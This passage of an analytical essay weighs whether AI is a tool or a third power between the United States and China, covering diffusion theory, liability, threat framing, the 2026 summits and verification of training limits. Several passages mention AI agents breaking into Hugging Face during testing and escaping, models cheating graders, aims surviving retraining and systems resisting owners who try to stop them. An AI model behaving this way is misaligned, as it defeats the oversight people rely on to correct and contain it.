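| Alien arrival | Yes | No | Perhaps, for its allies | Not if it takes sides | Joint defence, before either side seeks its help |
| Soviet Union in 1972 | Yes | Yes, but neither the United States nor China did | Leverage for Washington | No, China was more exposed | A tacit alliance that leaves other disputes open |
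| Nuclear war | No | Yes | The weapons deter attack | Roughly | Limits on weapons, with inspections |
| Pathogen | No | Usually not | No | No, it depends on health systems and luck | Early warning, with protection for whoever reports |
| Country of geniuses | Possibly | Yes | Yes, very large | Not if it obeys one side | Control it, contain it or bargain with it |
| AI in late 2026 | Not established | Yes, mostly the two rivals | Yes, more for the leader | For extinction, but not for lesser harms | Shared incident reports, and limits that each side can check |

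## The case that AI is a technology and not an actor

People build AI, sell it and decide what to use it for, so many critics class it with electricity and the steam engine. Comparisons with an asteroid, an alien or a hostile state instead treat AI as something that arrives from outside. In the critics' view, AI may change how much power the United States and China have, but it can't be a power itself. Their objections are largely independent, so answering one does not answer the others.

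### How technology spreads

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that people can keep AI under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future".

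They divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. People and companies then adopt the products, and their use spreads through the economy (diffusion). AI has most of its effects at the end of this process, which can move only as fast as organisations can change how they work.

Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little to raise American productivity for nearly 40 years. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the production line, which also required different workers and training.

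Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve. If $F$ is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, and newcomers learn from those who already use it, then

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = bF(1-F),$$

where $b$ measures how fast users learn and reorganise. The time it takes to get from 10% to 90% is $(2\ln 9)/b$, or about $4.4/b$. If $b$ is 0.15 a year, that is 29 years. To cut it to three years, $b$ would have to be about ten times as large. In effect, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that better AI models do little to raise $b$. They accept that 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years, against 20% within three years for personal computers, but they point out that a computer cost far more and that many people use AI only lightly.

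The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the same idea to great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as summarised in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues that leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on how widely a country can spread them. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, and Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Ding argues that the United States still came out ahead both times because it had more ordinary engineers who could put machine tools, and later computers, to use across the economy.

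In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed warfare and drew lessons for AI. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900 but still only a patchy global network in 1914, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change armies just as gradually, through many improvements in logistics, intelligence and communications. If AI follows electricity's timeline, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

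Ding and Dafoe also predict which militaries will benefit. Electrification needs skilled people and suppliers throughout the economy, which Russia didn't have. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to Russian marching orders. Russia's submarines compared much better with Britain's, because a submarine fleet needs only a small group of specialists. Ding and Dafoe warn that a single case can support only limited conclusions.

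If all this applies to AI, it would gain influence over decades, and only through organisations that chose to use it. The third-power claim would then be wrong about both when power shifts and who holds it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system has to succeed at unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A system that stole things or took instructions too literally would fail at the unimportant tasks, and its owner would redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, as further measurement did for the asteroid 2024 YR4.

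### What diffusion leaves out

Slow adoption limits AI's effect on an economy, but an attacker can use AI without reorganising an economy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They say their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and never depended on diffusion. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Thompson agreed with them about jobs and growth but thought the dangers were abnormal, because even developers don't know what a new model will be able to do.

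Ding and Dafoe's submarine comparison supports Thompson. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Hacking could be a similarly narrow application of AI that spreads in a few years while the rest of military AI takes decades. The military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, where logistics don't slow it down.

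Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their essay, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is sensible for an essay on the economy but leaves a large gap in an argument about superpowers. They also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment, after an organisation has decided to trust a system. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and nobody had given them access to the platform.

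Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that electricity couldn't redesign the factory. An AI agent might itself be able to raise $b$ by learning a company's procedures and rewriting its software. Ding and Dafoe mention autonomy as one difference between AI and electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, since something quite new can also start slowly.

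### What 2026 did to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that relatively few real-world intellectual tasks would be like chess, where AI far outperforms people. Mathematics now looks like one of them. Lin says in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* (2026) that machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived, and counts more than seven hundred mathematical papers that OpenAI released on October 6. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20.

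This result counts against the view that human ability is usually close to the limit. It counts much less against the theory of diffusion, because a proof is complete once a computer has checked it, and no organisation has to change how it works. Lin notes that many scientists in other fields, especially experimentalists, feel very differently about how close superintelligence is.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 predictions are that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A superpower needs both skills, and the mathematical results don't measure either of them.

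The economy has so far behaved as they expected. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. Software is a harder test, because programmers adopted AI early. Narayanan says in a September note that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that somebody can specify, leaving people with the work between those tasks.

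Narayanan (2026) makes one large exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In his September note, he says that human control could break if such a loop fully closed, and that regulation would do better to target the loop than the amount of computing power. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't show such a loop, since people still direct the research.

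The best-known defender of the technology view and many of its critics therefore agree about where the danger would be, but not about whether it is near or what would follow. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three predictions that people often accept or reject together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then transform the world within years. Diffusion theory is mainly an objection to the third. It is good evidence against a sudden economic takeover, but weak evidence on whether a laboratory could lose control of a system that hardly anyone had adopted.

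### Who answers for what AI does

Unlike the factual claim about diffusion, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's objection is about blame. She has argued since 2010 that people design robots, own them and choose their goals, directly or indirectly, and so remain responsible for what they do. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that a company could shift the blame to such a person, which might have no money to pay a victim and no reason to fear punishment.

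Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

Calling AI a superpower would give governments such excuses. If an AI agent built in one country shut down hospitals in the other, the first country's government could blame a third power. That would obscure the choices of the executives who decide what behaviour to reward in training, how much access an agent gets and whether to test it with its safeguards off. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a related complaint about technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who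 can make it safe, which makes their decision to build it look unavoidable.

The reply is that blaming an AI system need not reduce the blame on its maker. A dog has aims, and its owner still pays when it bites someone. Employers often answer for what their employees do at work, and many legal systems make the keeper of a tiger liable even if the keeper was careful. International law holds a state responsible when its soldiers exceed their orders. In these cases, recognising that something has a will of its own is a reason for stricter duties.

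States have also accepted responsibility for machines they no longer controlled. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed compensation, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The United States and China could adopt a similar rule for AI systems that run in their data centres.

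Describing a system's aims can even make its maker more accountable. A company that knows its training teaches a model to please the grader can hardly claim to be surprised when the model cheats. Calling the system a tool also gives the manufacturer an excuse, because it can say that the customer misused the product. The accountability argument is weaker for models with downloadable weights, since a victim might never find out who was running the copy.

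Bryson's objection is also about what people should say, which is separate from what is true. An AI system with lasting aims and independence would be a strategic actor even if companies found that convenient. Although the objection is a very good reason to name the developer whenever an agent does damage, it does little to show that the agent couldn't have been pursuing a goal.

### The language of threats

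In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars working in Copenhagen developed the theory of securitisation. The theory describes a process in which a speaker tells an audience that the survival of something they value is under threat. If the audience accepts this, the government can break its ordinary rules and use secrecy, emergency powers or force. The process can succeed whether or not the threat is real.

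Calling AI a "superpower" invites governments to respond as they usually do to a hostile superpower, largely with weapons and spies. Having a common enemy can also be bad for people in both countries. The United States and China found one in terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002 Washington designated a small Uyghur militant group as terrorist, and Beijing used the threat of terrorism for years to justify repression in Xinjiang. In 2020 the United States removed the group from one of its terrorism lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed.

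Narayanan and Kapoor think the same framing would backfire with AI. In their view, defending against superintelligence would mean uniting against "a common enemy, so to speak", and putting AI under central control. They worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwar or profit, and they recommend defending against those people by spreading power and resources more widely. If they are right, acting on a mistaken belief that AI is a third power would make the more likely dangers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck. They see no equivalent for AI, whose core techniques are widely known.

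The story of a race with China is the clearest example of threat language in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming study of how the industry used this story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

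The companies that warned about Chinese AI also did business with the government. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress about Chinese military spending on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to the New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

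This is good evidence that the story was useful to the companies, but the story could still be true, and some of those who told it plainly believed it. It also doesn't show how different American policy would have been without them. Transformer is itself connected to the events it describes. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the research institutions that the article says shaped policy under Joe Biden.

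On policy, the third-power claim and the race story mostly serve opposite interests. Companies used the race story to resist regulation and win government money, whereas the third-power claim is an argument for limits and for talking to Beijing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says the story of competition has made cooperation with China anathema to many people in American industry and government. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment try to counter that story by answering "Artificial intelligence is winning" when officials in Washington ask who is winning.

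But the interests behind the two stories overlap. Both describe the companies' product as powerful enough to decide the future, which investors like to hear. And strict control of frontier AI would favour the few companies that can afford to comply, a concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor also fear. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further and accuses AI technologists of using both the arms race and "existential" risk as a pretext to abandon long-established safety thresholds. OpenAI has invoked the race for years, and it invoked the dangers of superintelligence in its November 2026 proposal. A useful check on either argument is whether the speaker is asking for a rule that would burden the speaker and that somebody else would enforce.

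The best reply to the securitisation objection is that AI is already a security issue, with China as the threat, and that calling AI a tool doesn't prevent this. Restraint doesn't reliably follow from describing AI as a tool or as something more. The National Institute for Public Policy, for example, describes AI as a general-purpose capability and concludes that it is a matter of industrial competition, which arms control was never built to handle. *Artificial intelligence arms control* says that AI-based arms are developing "a mind of their own" and infers that controlling their spread is very important. *AI is not normal technology* also rejects the comparison with ordinary tools, but concludes that the West must keep control of AI.

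Still, the objection is a strong reason to choose words carefully. If a shared danger is enough to justify cooperation, calling the danger an enemy mainly adds a risk of secrecy and emergency powers.

### Several races

Other critics think there is no single contest that AI could win. *The Myth of the AI Race*, by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, describes separate competitions over the best models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons. A lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in another. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into factories. He thinks Washington's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China made this more likely.

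Kyle Chan says in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, partly because they have fewer chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. Transformer notes that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. Scharre calls the military side an "adoption competition" and points out that AI makes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

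These writers disagree about where each country is ahead. Many American analysts think China is good at putting AI to use, but according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Ding, he rates its capacity for diffusion much lower than the usual accounts do. That disagreement supports the objection, because it would be easier to tell who was ahead in a race with one finish line.

The objection most damages the warning that the United States and China will both lose the race to AGI and AI will win it. If China isn't running that race, it can't lose it in the same way. The objection also counts against the word "superpower". A superpower is strong in nearly every field, while AI in 2026 is superhuman at mathematics, very good at hacking and dependent on people for almost anything physical.

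But a single developer could lose control of superintelligence, so China would still be in danger if only American companies were racing to build it. The two countries would still share an interest in preventing a loss of control, though an agreement would be harder to reach. China would be offering to give up something it wasn't pursuing, so a negotiator would have to offer the United States something else or convince it that the race was dangerous for Americans.

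Kahl rejects the idea of a single AI race but still wants Washington to engage Beijing on the risks that advanced AI is likely to pose to both countries. RAND likewise counts managing large-scale risk among its five races. So the objection weakens the idea of a two-state race much more than the case for cooperation.

### Which observations would favour each side

Some of the most dramatic news about AI does little to settle whether it is an actor. If AI proved another famous theorem, that would show its ability but nothing about its aims. Diffusion theory predicts slow productivity growth, but such growth would also be compatible with a dangerous system in a single laboratory. Even another break-in by an agent pursuing only its assigned task would mostly be evidence that AI is dangerous rather than that it is an actor. The observations in the table would be more informative.

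| What to watch | Would favour the technology view | Would favour the actor view |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | People remain the bottleneck even when AI does nearly every task | A system designs and trains its successor with nobody directing the work |
| Unwanted aims | They disappear when developers change the reward or the instructions | The same aim returns in new settings and survives retraining |
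| Resources | Agents lose their access once the owner notices | A system keeps paying for its own computing after its owner tries to stop it |
| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained teams with simple tools keep up | AI clearly beats them, and gets people to act against their own interests |
| Dealings with governments | Every offer or threat turns out to come from a person | A system makes an offer of its own and its copies keep to it |

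The two sides of the table aren't equally easy to observe. One clear case of a system supporting itself against its owner's wishes would count heavily for the actor view, while a year without one would count only a little against it. Retraining is the most practical thing to test, because laboratories can run the experiment now. They could give a model an unwanted aim, train it to behave well, and then have a separate team that hasn't been told the aim test whether the model still has it.

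## How Washington and Beijing have treated AI

If the leaders of the United States and China see AI as a third power, or as an asteroid heading for both countries, they should agree on joint limits, such as caps on training and inspections to enforce them. If they see it as a tool, each should race to build the best one and try to keep it from the other. If they see it as a shared hazard, they should take narrow measures that make accidents less likely without taking away either side's advantage.

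The two governments' actions are evidence of what they believe about AI, though those beliefs could be wrong. The actions are also hard to interpret, because in a trust dilemma a government can be very afraid of AI and still race to develop it. Precautions that require little sacrifice are clearer evidence, since a frightened government would take them whether or not it trusted its rival.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

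American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's record, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same commitment. This was the first time the two countries had agreed on any restriction on the use of AI.

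The agreement required little change from either country. American policy already required a human decision, and there was no sign that China wanted to give a computer control of its arsenal. The statement didn't provide for any checks, and it didn't cover the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response, although a president with ten minutes to decide might depend on them almost completely. It is a good example of what the shared-hazard view predicts.

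The two countries continued to compete. On December 2, the United States tightened controls on exports of advanced memory chips and chip-making tools to China. The next day, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States.

### Beijing, Shanghai and Washington in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president in nearly nine years. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit, which Washington presented as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine, and concludes that they meant different things by the phrase.

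AI was a minor part of the summit's results. Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries, but the talks themselves took longer. Asia Times (2026) says Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue on July 21.

That same month, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai without the United States. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, three days after the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) describes WAICO as an intergovernmental body centred on open-source models and the Global South. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at its annual AI conference in July, according to Asia Times.

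WAICO couldn't limit frontier AI even if its members wanted it to, because most of the world's AI computing power is American. It could more easily spread Chinese models and standards. García Herrero calls China's language of responsible governance "a business opportunity", especially if American companies slow down. On that reading, WAICO is part of the competition, although poorer countries may still benefit from it.

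The Washington summit in September produced the first agreement specifically about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical. They establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The only notable difference is that the American text uses "SI", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

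Neither text limits what anyone may build. The agreement on coal was more specific. China will import at least 10 million metric tons from the United States in 2027 and 2028, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The two governments can evidently agree on numbers when they want to, but they set none for AI.

AI also got onto the summit's agenda through the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed it during consultations on economic and trade issues. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has since been the main American spokesman on the dialogue. If the two governments had thought of AI as a hostile power, they would more likely have sent their defence ministers. The agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries was a separate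 item.

The incident channel is the most useful result, although much about it is undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says that public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The definition of an incident is also unclear. If it covered only attacks on Chinese systems, for example, Beijing would have received no alert about July's break-in at Hugging Face, while a broader definition would have required Washington to report an embarrassing failure at one of its best laboratories.

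Even a simple phone line between the two governments would help a country that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks tell an accident from an attack. An accident is much easier to believe if the other government has already called to warn that an agent has escaped. But a government planning an attack could make the same call, so the warning would need to come with evidence, such as the agent's logs.

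### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods is more ambitious than a hotline, because each side would learn something about how the other decides that a model is safe. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

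After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the guardrails are not yet a joint limit, though they might become one.

Bessent described a more concrete agreement the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he gives two versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These differ greatly, because a drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first rule but could comply with the second if a general had ordered the battle.

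China hasn't confirmed either version in its published account of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent may still be right, because Xinhua published this before he spoke and short official accounts leave things out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement covers more than the nuclear statement but is weaker for now, because both governments put the nuclear statement in writing.

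Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as one test of the détente. Bessent praised the military agreement but said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

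Washington and Beijing have raced to build AI while taking a few precautions against shared hazards, and they haven't agreed on any joint limit. They have taken precautions more often since September, but none of the precautions stops either country from building the most powerful AI it can.

### How Washington talks about AI

On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That month, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, in a post quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The incident channel followed a day later.

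Trump's tone then softened, but only partly. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, he also told the other leaders there that he opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

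These positions are easier to reconcile if Trump's main concern is the United States' position relative to China. A one-sided rule would weaken that position and a global regulator might too, but a minimum standard that applied equally to both countries would not necessarily do so. His condition for accepting guardrails is more encouraging than it sounds, because it is close to the one a player in a trust dilemma would set. It could also be an excuse for rejecting them, since someone in Washington will think almost any rule favours China.

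Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "artificial". When the White House announces a channel for "SI incidents", it means incidents involving ordinary AI systems, not superintelligence in the usual sense. The term is therefore not evidence that the US government has accepted the premise of the third-power claim. Although the new name makes AI sound more powerful, nothing in American policy treats it as a party with interests of its own.

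### How Beijing talks about AI

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying that it "respects" Trump's term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). In Xinhua's account of the November meeting, Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence, while Trump speaks of super intelligence. The ministry's response was a courtesy to Trump and doesn't show whether Beijing expects superintelligence.

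China's response to American warnings was much less polite. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and the heads of several rival laboratories supported him. García Herrero reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering and that the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. Beijing had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's essay also called for tighter export controls and for democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. Chinese officials could see that as a proposal to stop the race while the United States is ahead.

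García Herrero thinks China has good reasons to refuse. Its models are catching up, and it is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. If she is right, China would give up more each year by accepting a limit on AI. It might then reject a freeze even if its leaders took the danger seriously, so the accusation of fearmongering doesn't show that they feel safe.

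Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a fuller account of China's fears in an essay on September 13. His main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could destroy social stability, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). His second was cyberthreats that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. He didn't mention human extinction. In both cases he treats AI as an instrument that people use against China, as one would expect from the head of a security service, who deals with human adversaries.

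Xi has consistently used broader language. At the Washington summit he said that AI should always be "under human control", ABC News reports, and he repeated the idea in Shenzhen. China's Global AI Governance Initiative used much the same words in October 2023, so they aren't evidence of new alarm, though they could be a response to the risk of losing control. In November, the party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals of its own, which is better evidence of a shift because it describes a specific way control could fail.

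Chinese officials also view talks more favourably than the word "fearmongering" suggests. After the September summit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) says the presidents agreed to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, wording that also puts the blame on users.

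### Chinese scholars on the shared threat

Some Chinese scholars accept the argument for a common interest in much the same form as Americans make it. In *Substantial ballast*, published in China Daily during the May summit, Jin (2026) said that no country could any longer deal alone with the misuse of AI or its demands on energy and data security. On the same page, in *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University cited Thomas Friedman's column on the two countries' common foe and agreed that AI creates threats that neither can manage alone. Cai included loss of control over autonomous systems among the topics for joint work.

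Cai also writes that without common guardrails, both countries could become less safe as each tries to protect itself by getting ahead. Cai suggests the two governments could start with incident reports, shared terms for risks, and exchanges on testing methods. By November, Bessent was promising something very similar.

But Cai says China would not accept American test results as an international standard, or safety evaluations that become "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". Cai also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. These conditions would allow everything the two countries have agreed so far, but they would make a binding limit much harder to check, since weights and training records are the most obvious things for an inspector to ask for.

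Beijing presumably didn't object to the article, since it appeared in a state newspaper, although the newspaper says the views are the author's own. The article is at least evidence that a Chinese expert can argue publicly for cooperation against a shared threat, and that the disagreement with Washington is partly about who would inspect.

### *AI 2040: Plan A* and what a verified deal would need

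*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the most developed proposal for acting on the shared interest, a verified deal in which each country accepts limits on its AI because it can check that the other is keeping to its own. This goes far beyond the agreements of 2026, which rely on each government's word. It could also meet Trump's condition, since a limit that binds both countries doesn't by itself put either further behind.

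A limit on the training of new models is the simplest to consider, and to enforce it inspectors would have to do four things:

1. Find out how many AI chips each country has, and where they are.
2. Check what those chips are doing.
3. Do this without learning secrets that would help a rival.
4. Detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

Counting the chips is probably the easiest part. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city. Small sites are harder to detect. A site with five thousand chips might use about 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

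American policy makes it harder in one respect to count the chips in China. Nvidia's sales to China are recorded, but Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own supply. As China uses more of its own chips, Washington can learn less from American sales records and would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

To check what the chips are doing, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots matched the record. If a share $f$ of the chips had worked on a secret run, and each of those chips held a snapshot of it, a sample of $n$ chips would include at least one of them with probability

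$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of a country's chips were used to cheat, inspectors who sampled 300 chips would catch it about 95% of the time. The sample size they need hardly depends on how many chips the country has, so they could cover a million chips almost as easily as ten thousand. But they can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss cheating in a secret data centre.

How much damage could a secret data centre do? Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forbidden training run would take three months on 100,000 chips, and that one country has hidden 5,000. The run would take 20 times as long, or five years. That sounds safe, but training methods keep improving. A 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued, the hidden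 chips would become steadily more dangerous:

| When the secret run starts | How long it takes | When it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 60 months | Month 60 |
| After 8 months | 30 months | Month 38 |
| After 16 months | 15 months | Month 31 |
| After 24 months | 7.5 months | Month 31.5 |

The cheating country does best to wait about a year and a half, and it finishes roughly two and a half years after the deal begins. If research moved twice as fast, so that the requirement halved every four months, the country could finish in about 19 months. A deal that limited chips but not research would therefore delay a cheating country less as AI took over more of the research. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, or the two countries would have to limit research as well.

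A limit on AI research would be very hard to verify. A new training method can fit in a short document, and even METR, working inside Anthropic, could measure the pace of research only roughly. The two governments could instead restrict the use of AI agents for AI research, which requires many chips that could be inspected. But they would then have to distinguish an agent improving a model from one fixing a website, and the programming can look much the same.

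Cai's conditions matter most for secrecy. Inspectors could avoid seeing a model's weights if a sealed computer compared the snapshots with the training records and reported only whether they matched. Both countries would have to trust that computer. The United States would worry that a Chinese-built one had been rigged to report compliance, and China would worry that an American-built one was sending Chinese secrets to the United States. Engineers from the two countries might build it together, or each country might check the results on its own machine. The engineering is difficult, but the two governments could start on it before they trusted each other, and the exchanges on model testing that Bessent described would be a natural starting point.

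It is unclear whether anyone will ask for such a system. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Research on verification would be a cheap precaution for a government that feared losing control of AI but didn't trust its rival. A large, publicly announced programme of such research would therefore be better evidence of what the two governments believe than another statement about human control.

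### The countries left out

Other countries object that a bargain between the United States and China would decide their future without them. García Herrero calls this exclusion of every country but two the "N-2 problem". In September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen supported pacing AI development, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. Neither had any visible effect on the Trump–Xi summit. Europe already has a law covering model evaluation and incident reporting, but European developers build few of the leading models. García Herrero expects the world to divide into an American-led club of allies and a Chinese-led club for the Global South, while Washington and Beijing handle their own incidents privately.

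Cai makes a similar point from China, where the argument also suits the government. Global AI governance "cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers", Cai writes, and countries in the Global South should help to make the rules. WAICO gives them a place to do so, although China founded and hosts it.

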